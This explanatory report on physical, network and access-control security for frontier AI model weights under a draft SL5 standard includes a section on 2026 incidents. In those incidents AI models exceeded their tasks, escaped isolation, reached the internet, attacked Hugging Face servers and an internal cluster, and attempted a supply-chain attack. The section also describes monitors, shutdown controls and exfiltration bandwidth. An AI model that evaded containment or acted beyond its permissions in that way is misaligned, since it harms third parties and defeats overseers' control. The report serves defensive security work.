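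Each section of the system is also limited to one false alarm per 30 days, because guards who hear false alarms every night stop believing them. After each alarm, guards secure the outside until a cleared person arrives, normally within an hour, to inspect the interior. If a laboratory follows the SL5 rule that nobody may be alone in a Red Zone, it needs two cleared people on call.

The 2012 break-in at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, shows what happens without this discipline. On 28 July three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the outside of the building that stores highly enriched uranium. In August the US Energy Department's inspector general reported that the alarms had worked, but that a camera that should have shown guards the breach had been broken for about six months. Guards had become used to false alarms. Some heard the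 activists hammering on the building and assumed it was maintenance work, and the first officer to reach them did not promptly take control of the scene.

Y-12's defences cost far more than most AI companies could afford, but a working camera and a prompt response should have been enough to stop three people on foot. An unannounced test would have revealed both the broken camera and the slow response. In such a test, a tester sets off a fence sensor at night, and someone times how long one guard takes to see the cause on a screen and how long another takes to reach the spot. Checking the repair log is even easier, and can show whether the site has been relying on a camera that has been broken for weeks.

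### Signals that leak through walls

Electronic equipment emits radio waves and sound and causes small fluctuations on its power line, and someone with a receiver nearby can sometimes recover information from these. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the measures against such leaks. In an ordinary SCIF, a certified specialist reviews the plans and decides which measures the site needs. Thiergart and colleagues require TEMPEST measures in every Red Zone, with radio shielding around the perimeter and dedicated equipment to smooth the power supply. They require all equipment to be wired, with any wireless parts removed or disabled. Cables that carry Weight Enclave traffic out of the Red Zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduit even if the traffic is encrypted, whereas an ordinary SCIF requires this only for unencrypted traffic.

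The racks that process the protected weights get a second shield. The draft cites NSA 94-106, the US National Security Agency's specification for shielded enclosures. According to MIRI, tests indicate that some enclosures designed to meet it reduce radio signals between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels.

Every 10 decibels of attenuation divides a signal's power by ten, so a reduction of 100 decibels divides it by ten billion. One watt of emitted power becomes a tenth of a billionth of a watt. Radio power in open space also falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver one metre from the shielded rack would pick up about as much as a receiver 100 kilometres from an unshielded one.

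Without that shielding, a thief could steal data through the radio signals that computers emit. The fastest such leak from unmodified hardware that MIRI knows of is BitJabber, which uses emissions from a computer's memory chips. Its inventors sent 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete. At that rate, the hypothetical laboratory's 2 terabytes of weights would take five years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than three thousandths of a second.

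Shielding against radio leaks thus protects small secrets more than it protects the weights. But one of those secrets may be the key to an encrypted copy of the weights, in which case the model's size no longer protects it. A laboratory that accepts weaker shielding because its model is large should first make sure its keys can't leak.

Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether racks need the full attenuation in NSA 94-106 or could manage with less. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives a way to think about it. It sets the greatest number of bits per second, C, that a channel can carry:

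C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here B is the bandwidth, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. To limit a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second, a designer has to push the signal about 62 decibels below the noise, to less than a millionth of its power. Shielding lowers S, and a jammer raises N by broadcasting random noise, so a site with jammers can achieve the same limit with a thinner or leakier enclosure.

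### What an AI data centre makes harder

Signals escape shielding mainly through its openings, rarely through the metal. By MIRI's figures, a millimetre of mild steel absorbs more than 1,000 decibels at BitJabber's frequency. AI racks need many openings because they draw a lot of power, give off a lot of heat and exchange data over many optical fibres. MIRI concludes that achieving 100 decibels of shielding around such racks would take complex engineering at every opening.

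Power cables are the most difficult to secure. Filters can block high-frequency signals on a cable, but they have to let the mains current through and usually also pass some frequencies in the kilohertz range. For a group of eight racks with 64 power cables, MIRI calculates a theoretical limit of 640,000 to 4.3 million bits per second through these unblocked frequencies. At the higher rate, the invented laboratory's weights would leak in about 43 days. This is a worst case, since it requires hidden transmitters on all 64 cables and someone able to read them all, but it shows why one filter at the building's main supply isn't enough.

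Signals can also travel through cooling water and its pipes. The water conducts electrical signals, and both carry ultrasound well. MIRI suggests breaking the column of water by letting it fall through open air inside a transparent tank, and grounding the water in the tank. Air cooling avoids this problem but requires large ducts, each of which needs bars, sound treatment and shielding. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether separate Red Zones may share cooling, power or fire suppression at all.

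A data hall's size and the frequent changes to its contents also make it harder to keep shielded. A SCIF for a few analysts can stay the same for years. A data hall receives new processors, loses failed ones and may be refitted for the next generation of hardware, and each delivery requires opening a door in the shield. The seals around that door wear, and a technician who reroutes a cable through a gap can make the shielding ineffective. MIRI proposes a simple test in which an inspector switches on a transmitter inside the enclosure and measures how much of the signal escapes. It would make sense to repeat this test after every major hardware change as well as on a fixed schedule.

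MIRI also offers a cheaper design that an operator could add to an existing data centre. It puts sheet-metal enclosures around groups of eight racks, leads cables and air through passages with at least two right-angle bends, and adds filters, jammers and sensors. The parts would cost an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. However, the design comes from a three-week research project and nobody has built it yet. It is also meant for a different purpose, which is to let inspectors check that a data centre's owner is keeping an international agreement. It tolerates leaks of a few thousand bits per second because the owner loses if he is caught even once, but a spy who has just obtained an encryption key may not mind being caught afterwards. The design is promising for protecting weights, but a laboratory shouldn't rely on it to protect keys.

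A company can easily install locks, alarms, duct bars, lockers and noise generators that mask conversation in a building it already occupies. It can also add mantraps if the lobby has space. Structural shielding is much harder to add. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) report in *Leasing SCIF Space*, a law firm's briefing for landlords and contractors, that ODNI revised the SCIF rules in 2025 and now requires radio shielding within the walls, ceilings and doors. They expect many existing SCIFs to need complete rebuilding, and warn that a retrofit can cost more than starting again. Thiergart and colleagues still cite the 2020 edition of the technical specifications, so a builder should get the current text from ODNI before ordering materials.

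According to the same briefing, accreditation alone usually takes 12 to 18 months. The SL5 Task Force's six-month target for activating SL5 is therefore realistic only if the shielded building already exists. The site, power supply, cooling system and shielded racks all have to be settled years ahead, but some questions that affect them are still open. For example, Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether a Weight Enclave needs its own racks, room or building. A company that builds now should leave enough space to meet the strictest requirement, because adding a second building later would be much slower than leaving part of a large one empty.

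Ordinary data-centre standards won't fill these gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that these standards rarely recommend adequate controls on emissions outside classified settings. Builders can draw on newer material. The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications (2026), which the US armed forces use in construction contracts, gained a 70-page section on radio shielding in May. NIST, the US standards agency, released the first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) in July.

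The table shows where the SL5 draft departs from the US technical specifications of 2021.

| Feature | US SCIF specifications | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outer layers of security | Optional inside the US, in return for lighter walls and a slower response | Part of every design |
| Windows | As few as possible, and none that open | None, unless a safety code requires one |
| Shielding against emissions | Where a specialist recommends it | Every Red Zone |
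| Alarm response, open storage | 5 minutes, or 15 with outer layers | 5 minutes |
| Entrances | An entrance lobby where practical, for privacy and sound | Two interlocked doors at every entry and exit |
| Who approves the room | A government accrediting official | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |

The SL5 draft is weaker than the government system only in the last row. In the government system, the site security manager carries out the work and a separate official approves it. Under the draft, the site security manager may approve her own building, probably while colleagues are waiting to move in. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Until they do, a company could hire a retired government accreditor to inspect the building and report to the board. That would cost little and restore some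 of the lost independence.

### One person through the door

A researcher arriving at the invented laboratory leaves her phone, watch, earphones and car key in a locker in the Black Zone. Car keys are easy to forget, but many contain a radio transmitter. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center rates calculators and receive-only radios as low risk, voice-only phones as medium and smartphones as high. An accrediting official can allow some higher-risk devices if technicians have disabled the dangerous parts. The SL5 draft is simpler and stricter, banning cameras, microphones and all wireless devices. Medical devices such as hearing aids and insulin pumps are harder to restrict because the wearer may need them all day. The US specifications call for a technical review of each medical device and compliance with disability law, and a private laboratory will need a similar procedure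 before the first employee with such a device arrives.

She then enters a mantrap, a small space between two interlocked doors. The outer door closes behind her before the inner one can open, and sensors check that nobody has slipped in with her. If the sensors detect two people, neither can go any further. The SL5 draft requires a mantrap at every entrance and exit of a Red Zone. At 30 seconds per person, the invented laboratory could get its 100 model staff through one mantrap in 50 minutes. Getting all 500 staff through it would take more than four hours, so an all-research rule would need several entrances or staggered shifts.

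People prove their identity inside the mantrap. When no guard is there to recognise them, the US specifications require any two of a badge, a PIN and a biometric such as a fingerprint or iris scan. The system may admit an unauthorised person at most once in 10,000 attempts and reject an authorised one at most once in 1,000. If 100 people each enter four times a day, that allows about two wrongful rejections in a working week. The laboratory needs a guard on hand to deal with these rejections, or staff will start holding doors for each other.

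A badge and a PIN satisfy this rule, but they are a poor combination because an employee can give both to someone else. According to the US Justice Department's 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his building in December 2023, so he seemed to be at work in the United States when he was in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. The badge scanning was not one of the charges, so the verdict doesn't settle that allegation.

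A fingerprint check, or a guard who compared the face with the photograph, should have exposed the trick at the first scan. Neither would have prevented most of the theft, because the indictment describes Ding uploading files to a personal account from May 2022 onwards. The security team could easily have found the flaw by asking an employee to lend her badge to a colleague for a day, telling nobody else, and checking whether the door, a guard or the attendance records revealed it. In the SL5 draft, credential sharing is one of the two abuses that mantraps are supposed to prevent, but they prevent it only if one of the required proofs of identity is biometric.

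Guards also have to decide how often to search people. Random searches work well against repeated small thefts but badly against a single large one. If guards search one person in ten on the way out, someone who takes out a few pages on 20 different days has an 88 percent chance of being searched at least once. Someone who leaves once with the entire model on a pocket-sized drive has a 10 percent chance of being searched. The invented laboratory should therefore search everyone who leaves an area where people can copy weights, and could use random searches elsewhere. Even a thorough search can miss a small memory card, so it also matters that the machines inside have no port for one.

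When the researcher leaves, she goes back through the mantrap and the system records her exit. Many offices record only entries, so their records don't show who is still inside. With both records, the system can refuse a badge that is used to enter twice without an exit in between, and guards can check that the room is empty before they lock it. The US specifications require the last person out of a SCIF to set the alarm. They also require a separate combination lock on the door, because they don't accept the electronic entry system as the lock on an empty SCIF.

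The rule against being alone in the Red Zone conflicts with a mantrap that admits one person at a time. The first researcher to arrive each day would be alone until the second came through, and the last to leave would be alone once the others had gone. A vetted guard posted inside would solve this, as would a larger mantrap that admits a verified pair.

Fire exits are a bigger weakness. Building codes require them, and the US specifications require them to be alarmed at all hours and to have no handle on the outside. But in an evacuation everyone leaves at once through doors where nobody searches them, so anyone who wants to smuggle out a drive has a reason to set off the fire alarm. The laboratory can reduce that incentive by choosing an assembly point inside the site fence and searching people there before they go home.

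### Repair staff and the things they carry

Vendors and repair technicians are the hardest people to admit safely. They come at short notice, often when something important has broken, and they bring tools, spare parts and laptops meant to connect to the machines. Thiergart and colleagues apply the usual visitor rule to them, which requires a continuous escort and a log. In a government SCIF inside the United States, network technicians must have U.S. citizenship, permanent residence or a similar protected status, and a cleared person must escort them.

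An escort watching a technician replace a network card probably can't tell whether the new card contains a hidden transmitter or the diagnostic program copied a key. The escort should therefore be an engineer who understands the equipment, and such engineers are expensive and busy. If the invented laboratory has 20 three-hour vendor visits a month, and two authorised people must be present at all times, as the SL5 draft requires, the visits would take up 120 hours of vetted staff time a month, about three-quarters of a full-time job. With that workload, it may be better to hire repair staff, vet them like everyone else, and call in the vendor only for unusual faults.

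Separating the technician from his equipment also helps. The laboratory can keep its own tools and diagnostic laptops permanently in the Red Zone, so the technician brings none. New parts go through inspection before he touches them. Failed drives and memory should stay on site until the laboratory destroys them, even if that voids a warranty, because a part too broken to run may still hold readable data.

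Inspecting only a sample of new parts is weak protection against a careful attacker. If a fraction p of the parts contains a hidden device and the laboratory examines n of them perfectly, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the attacker has altered 2 percent of parts, examining 149 gives a 95 percent chance of finding one. If the attacker has altered only one part in a thousand, the laboratory has to examine almost 3,000 for the same chance. Thiergart and colleagues ask for physical inspection of critical components before first use, possibly with X-rays. That inspection should cover every part that goes next to the weights.

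Maintenance on the alarm system needs the most care, since a technician may have to switch off sensors to work on them. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lets only a cleared administrator or the SCIF's security officer start such work, and any disabled sensor must show up at the monitoring station. The sensor must come back on the next time someone switches the system from armed to disarmed. A good test is to have the escort deliberately leave one sensor off at the end of a visit and see whether the monitoring station's staff call about it.

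## Cutting the network and moving data across the gap

Guards and mantraps control what people carry out of a Red Zone, but data can also leave over a network cable. A laboratory therefore has to decide how completely to disconnect the computers inside. Companies call many different arrangements "isolated" or "offline", and some are far easier to defeat than others.

### Four degrees of isolation

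| Degree | What can pass | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered connection | Traffic to and from approved destinations | The filter's software and rules, the people who can change them, and every approved destination |
| No internet route | Traffic between machines on the internal network | The settings that separate the networks, and every internal machine that has its own outside connection |
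| One-way link | Data in a single direction | The link's hardware, the absence of a return path, and the checks on what arrives |
| Full air gap | Nothing by cable or radio; people carry drives | The people, the drives, the searches at the door and the shielding |

On a filtered connection, a firewall or similar device checks each message against rules about its address, type or contents. It can let a researcher download an approved software package and block her other requests. OpenAI's reported deny-by-default policy works this way. Filtering is convenient, but a thief can get stolen data out by posting it on a single approved website that accepts posts from strangers. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce a passage in which NIST notes that the most advanced filtering devices are generally not available off the shelf.

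Engineers can go further and remove the internet route, so that machines inside can reach each other but nothing forwards their traffic to the outside. But some internal machines usually keep their own outside connection, for example to download updates or store backups, and an attacker who takes over one of them has a way out. In a rented cloud, the separation between networks is a software setting, and a mistake in it may go unnoticed for months.

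A one-way link, or data diode, is typically an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. No light can travel back, whatever software an attacker controls. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to send spare copies, and ordinary web browsing doesn't work because it needs replies. A diode that points inwards stops secrets from leaving through the link but can still let in a malicious file. One that points outwards lets the laboratory send its logs to a distant monitoring station without accepting commands in return, but a thief inside could send the weights along the same fibre.

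With a full air gap, data crosses only when somebody carries it. The SL5 Standard requires this for its whole isolated network, but the encrypted links between its sites run over cables that leave the company's property. On those links, encryption devices at each end protect the data in place of a physical gap. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two of these devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. They are still unsure whether even several devices can secure a long-distance link against a state.

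The Weight Enclaves are also described as air-gapped, although they accept code and answer queries from the wider network. Their boundary is closer to a very restrictive filtered connection. Anyone judging a facility should ask for a diagram of every cable that crosses each boundary, because the label alone doesn't show how isolated the facility is.

### Bringing data and code in

Even an air-gapped laboratory needs new training data, test questions, software updates and research papers, and any of them can carry an attack. Under the SL5 draft, all outside data arrives in a staging area, a set of machines physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools there look for poisoned training examples, malicious code and text written to make a model misbehave. They also check images, audio and video, since a model may take in any of these. Data that passes can move inside, and the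 rest goes into quarantine, where a person clears or rejects it.

Human reviewers check only what the tools flag or can't process, and the draft lets a laboratory check just a sample of that. Suppose the invented laboratory takes in 10 million documents a day and the tools flag one in a thousand. If a reviewer can check 400 documents a day, checking all 10,000 flagged documents would take 25 reviewers. Stricter screening would catch more attacks but require more reviewers, so the laboratory should use the strictest settings only for training data and for code that runs its infrastructure.

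A poisoned document that no tool flags is a more serious problem. Thiergart and colleagues state that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and they don't know whether research will change that. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in October 2025 that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested poisoning may be easier than people had believed. Staging is still useful because it gives the laboratory a record of where each file came from. Holding routine data in staging for a few weeks also gives outsiders time to discover and report a poisoned source before anyone trains on it.

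Every program needs a signature before it can run in a Weight Enclave. The signature is a short code that an authorised person computes from the program's contents and a secret key. The enclave's processors reject any program whose signature doesn't match, so a program changed by even one character after approval won't run. But a signature shows only who approved a program and that it is unaltered, so the enclave will still run an approved program with a hidden function that the reviewer missed.

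Thiergart and colleagues also warn of composition attacks, in which someone combines several authorised operations to get data out. Current AI processors have no mechanism against these attacks. The signing key needs at least as much protection as the weights, because whoever holds it can run any program alongside the weights.

### Letting results out

A reviewer should check both the form and the meaning of any results that leave the isolated network altogether, such as a paper or a safety report. In a table of 10,000 measurements with 16 digits each, the last ten digits of each number could hide about 41 kilobytes in total, which is enough for a training script or more than a thousand encryption keys. Rounding every number to three digits destroys the hidden data and rarely harms the result. Plain text is also safer than a formatted document, which has many places to hide data.

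The boundary of a Weight Enclave carries too much traffic for a person to read. The SL5 draft calls for tools that look there for hidden messages and unusual traffic patterns, but its main defence is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. The limit works even if every other check fails and nobody notices the theft. The time T, in seconds, to send a file of S bytes at r bits per second is:

T = 8 × S / r

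For the invented laboratory's 2 terabytes of weights, this gives:

| Rate out of the enclave | Time to send the weights |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 40 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 50 kilobits per second | 10 years |

Thiergart and colleagues leave the choice of data rate to each laboratory, which should set it low enough that stealing its model would take too long to be worthwhile. If only people read the model's answers, the limit can be very low. A hundred people reading continuously at 250 words a minute need only about 20 kilobits per second, so a limit of 50 would be plenty.

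Automated research needs far more bandwidth. Suppose 1,000 copies of the model run experiments on the wider network, and each produces 100 tokens, or about 400 characters, per second. Their text alone needs 3.2 megabits per second, and at that rate copying out the weights would take 58 days. Companies close to automating AI research will therefore find it hardest to keep the limit low, although they need it most.

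The draft suggests processing the output inside the enclave before it crosses the gap. If nine-tenths of the text is the model's reasoning and no program outside needs it, removing it cuts the required rate to 320 kilobits per second, and at that rate the theft would take 19 months. The model could also send out only a general plan for an experiment, and weaker models on the wider network could write the code.

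A designer should base the rate limit on the smallest useful copy of the model. If a thief can round the weights to a quarter of their size and the model is still useful, copying it out takes 46 days instead of 185. The limit also does not protect methods or keys, because these can be very small. At 1 megabit per second, a thief can send out a 100-kilobyte training script in less than a second.

### Drives and couriers

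A pocket drive that writes 1 gigabyte per second can record 2 terabytes in 33 minutes, so capping a laboratory's network at 1 megabit per second adds very little security if one machine still has a working port for the drive.

Legitimate transfers that exceed the limit, such as moving a model to a second data centre, go on the encrypted drives that Thiergart and colleagues require. A courier who delivers a 2-terabyte drive in two hours moves data at an average of 2.2 gigabits per second, more than 2,000 times the speed of the capped line. This makes a drive the fastest way for either the company or a thief to move data out of the building.

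Encryption makes a stolen drive useless unless the thief also gets the key. The key should therefore travel by a different route, and only after the receiving site has confirmed the drive's serial number. Guards at both ends should count the drives. A returning drive should go through staging like any other incoming data, since someone may have altered it on the way.

Once the company moves a model's weights to machines that serve the public, the isolated network protects only the model's successor and the code that produced it.

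### Why training has to stay in one building

The SL5 draft confines each Weight Enclave to a single facility and forbids direct network links between enclaves at different sites. A link fast enough to split training between two sites would also let a thief steal the model quickly. At 400 gigabits per second, a thief who defeated the encryption could copy the model in less than a minute.

Training a large model normally involves thousands of processors working in sync. Each group of processors calculates weight changes from its own batch of data, and the groups combine their results before starting the next batch. For a 2-terabyte model, the full set of changes may also be about 2 terabytes. Fast cables inside one building can carry that much data every few seconds, but one exchange would take about 185 days over a line capped at 1 megabit per second.

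Couriers would be faster but still far too slow for ordinary training. If a batch takes ten seconds, each site would complete 8,640 batches between daily exchanges of drives, and the two copies of the model would drift apart throughout that time. Thiergart and colleagues mention the speculative option of exchanging changes daily by drive during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. They don't claim it would work, and they acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rule.

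A company that follows the draft should therefore plan for one site with enough space and power for its biggest training run. It can still use other sites for separate models, or for experiments that don't need the weights. To run the protected model at a second site, it would have to build another enclave there and guard another copy of the weights.

### RAND's data centre for finished models

A company that only wants to run a finished model can isolate it much more strictly than one still experimenting on it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility for this. The design divides the system into partitions, controls what passes with one-way data diodes, and leaves out every function the service doesn't need. For the most critical components, it uses formal methods (mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification) down to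 the level of the circuits.

Questions have to go in and answers have to come out, so the facility needs a path in each direction. Diodes can keep the two paths separate, so the machine that reads an outsider's question needs no line back to the outsider. An attacker who takes over that machine can't use it to send the weights out directly. But a diode doesn't limit how much text leaves on the outgoing path, so a rival could still collect answers and train a model on them.

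RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software rules out most research, including fine-tuning and interpretability, and would be a poor fit for a commercial chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks.

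According to RAND, proven technology is enough to build one of these centres today. But RAND also urges interested organisations to begin detailed design and prototyping, so the centre is still an untested proposal. The proofs can show that a circuit design is correct, but they can't rule out that a supplier secretly altered the chip.

### The incidents of 2026

Several organisations discovered in 2026 that they had less control over their models' internet use than they thought. The best documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main actor was an unreleased research model that the company was testing for hacking ability, with reduced safeguards. Copies of the model regained internet access on 8 July, three days after OpenAI opened a security incident over earlier activity. Between 11 and 13 July, they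 ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

They then returned to OpenAI's own systems and gained full administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that four services were compromised.

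The delay before the alarm matters more to a designer than the number of servers. About eight weeks passed between the first unintended access, on 26 May, and the alarm. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to the July incident didn't understand how serious it was. In the 11 days from 8 to 19 July alone, a 1-gigabit line could have carried the invented laboratory's weights 59 times.

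In the second OpenAI incident, on 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. This time a monitor, a second model that watches the one in training, detected it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported, and resumed on 1 October.

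In both OpenAI incidents, isolation failed because it depended on software and settings with weaknesses that the models found.

In AISI's incident, by contrast, the agents were allowed to use the internet. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that testers had given them access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI disclosed this in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. In October, it published an analysis of why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software or services that the target relies on.

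OpenAI lost training time and also faced legal action. California sued the company in November, and state attorney general Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure of 80 is the state's allegation, not a court's finding.

### What OpenAI and AISI changed

Right after the July attack, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It examined each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

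The same document set a design rule that the failure of one program or supporting service should not, by itself, give a model access to the internet or to another internal network. To achieve this, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced permanent administrator rights. It also extended its automated monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

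The September incident showed that these changes were not enough. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October, the company announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

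Models still have to learn to use the web, so OpenAI built a substitute. Madhyamam's *ഇന്റർനെറ്റില്ലാതെ എ.ഐ പരിശീലനം!* describes it as a large store of saved and indexed web pages. A model can practise searching and using web applications there without contacting a real server, which removes one reason for keeping a live connection. The saved pages are still outside data, however, so a laboratory following the SL5 draft would have to screen them in staging first.

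OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. It is better for a company to find such holes itself, but the results show that a boundary its engineers had strengthened still had several.

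OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that frontier training should take place with no live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That precaution is sensible, but it suggests that a route to the internet could still exist. On the scale above, OpenAI's training environment seems to be a network with no internet route rather than a full air gap.

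A central system called Control Room can stop any research task within 35 seconds of an order. The Insider explains that the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before it produces output. The software stores each permission briefly, which causes the delay. If Control Room fails, frontier models stop until it is working again, so an attacker can't bypass this control by crashing it.

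In 35 seconds, a 1-gigabit-per-second line carries 4.4 gigabytes, about 0.2 percent of the hypothetical laboratory's weights. Cutting the connection that quickly would prevent theft of the complete model if someone gives the order in time, but it wouldn't prevent theft of a key or a short piece of code.

The no-internet rule covers training but not later internal use, when OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, as IT之家 reports. The company then relies more on the model's training, other safeguards and live monitoring. Under the SL5 draft, a protected model would stay on the isolated network during internal use as well. This difference matters because an unreleased model is just as valuable to a thief after training as during it, and may be more capable.

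Before resuming most of its testing in the week of 1 October, AISI tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments. It describes these changes as a first phase. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, warns that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their models. AISI wants to help the industry agree on better practices, not to impose requirements. Anthropic temporarily removed live internet access from all its internal model evaluations, according to Madhyamam.

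Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's new boundaries comes from OpenAI. In November it agreed to admit four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, they will mainly study how the models behave and whether monitoring would catch misconduct. None of them is specifically assigned to attack the network boundary, and adding that task would be valuable.

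### Why the incidents say little about guarded rooms

The models in these incidents acted over networks, so a mantrap at the entrance would have made no difference. None of the incidents involved a stolen badge, an unlocked door or a visitor with a hidden drive. Nobody tried to get past armed guards, so the incidents are not evidence for or against having them. The case for guarded rooms has to be based on evidence about thieves and insiders.

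The evidence about networks is much stronger. Software-based isolation failed twice at one company within three months, the second time after the company had strengthened its defences. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, told Alspach that testers now need a "true air gap". Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl agreed that companies should consider one. Both work for firms that sell security products or services, but the incidents support them on this point. If the July test had run on machines with no physical connection to the internet, the models could not have reached Hugging Face over the network.

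An air gap would have done less to prevent the rest of the July incident. The models also took over one of OpenAI's own clusters and communicated with each other when they should have been working separately. Both could happen on a network with no outside connection. An air-gapped laboratory still needs barriers between internal systems, especially between the model and the machines that store its weights or control its training.

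AISI's case needs a different remedy, because the testers had chosen to provide the internet connection. An air gap would have prevented the harm only by preventing that kind of test. A simulated network is often enough for a test that needs something like the internet. If a test needs the real internet, the laboratory has to decide in advance which outside systems the model may contact and who will stop the test if it contacts others.

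Guarded rooms help keep an air gap in place. Anyone who can reach a disconnected machine could break the gap by plugging in a cable or a phone, whether to steal the weights or to download a missing file. Locks and searches make that harder, and regular inspections can find the connection afterwards. To test this, the invented laboratory could have an employee attach a harmless wireless device to a machine on the isolated network without warning the security team, then time how long the team takes to find it.

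## Assigning roles and permissions

Guards and an air gap keep outsiders away from a model, but the laboratory still has to decide what each approved person may do inside. If everyone in the Red Zone had the same access, any one of them could copy the weights. The usual solution is role-based access control, which assigns permissions to roles and gives people permissions only through the roles they hold.

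NIST traces its role-based access control model to a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn. Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn proposed a consolidated version in 2000, which became a US industry standard in 2004. The definitions below follow *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996).

### Users, roles and permissions

A role is a job function, such as training the model. A permission is approval to take a particular action on a particular object, such as reading a file. The user assignment (UA) list records who holds which role, and the permission assignment (PA) list records which permissions each role includes. One person can hold several roles, and several roles can include the same permission.

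A session is a period of work by one user, who switches on some or all of her roles for it. In session s she can do whatever at least one active role allows:

permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r in roles(s) }

The set roles(s) contains the roles active in session s, and the user must hold each of them according to UA. A researcher who is allowed to fine-tune the model but only wants to ask it questions today can leave her trainer role inactive. If malicious code takes over that session, it can ask the model questions but can't change it.

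Roles also make permissions easier to review. If 100 people need 40 permissions each and an administrator grants them one by one, a reviewer has 4,000 grants to check. If the administrator instead sets up eight roles with 40 permissions each and gives each person one role, the reviewer has 420 entries to check, 320 for the permissions in each role and 100 for the role each person holds.

According to Sandhu and colleagues, many products that claim to use roles don't really do so. They suggest that finding out what a role allows should be about as easy as finding out who holds it, and that only a few people should be able to change either. User groups in the Unix operating system usually meet neither condition, because finding everything a group can open may mean searching the whole file system, and anyone who owns a folder can open it to a group.

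In a role hierarchy, senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones. This saves work but can give too much power to the people at the top. If a research director inherits the permissions of both the staff who train a model and the staff who approve its release, she can do both alone. The director of the invented laboratory should therefore inherit neither set of permissions.

Separation of duties is a rule that no person may hold or use two roles that together permit a harmful act. The static form forbids anyone to hold both roles, while the dynamic form lets a person hold both but not use both in the same session. A small team might need the dynamic form because its engineers take turns writing and reviewing code. It is too weak for releases, because someone could change a model on Monday and approve its release in a new session on Tuesday.

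Even a static rule fails when people change jobs. A trainer who joins the release team in May could approve the model she trained in April. The laboratory therefore also needs a rule that people cannot approve models they have worked on. Sandhu and colleagues treat control over sequences of operations as outside role-based access control, so the laboratory needs additional software to enforce this rule and to ensure that models are tested before release.

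Under discretionary access control, a file's owner chooses who can open it, as with shared documents in most offices. This suits model weights poorly, because a researcher who made a copy could share it. Military systems often use labels, so that only people cleared for secret material can open a secret file, whatever its owner wants. Labels restrict where information can flow, but they don't by themselves stop the same person from training a model and releasing it. Under attribute-based control, each request is granted or denied based on facts such as the project, the time or the user's nationality. This is more flexible, but it makes it harder to work out in advance everything a person can do. A laboratory can combine these methods and grant access only when all of them allow it.

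### A role table for doors and files

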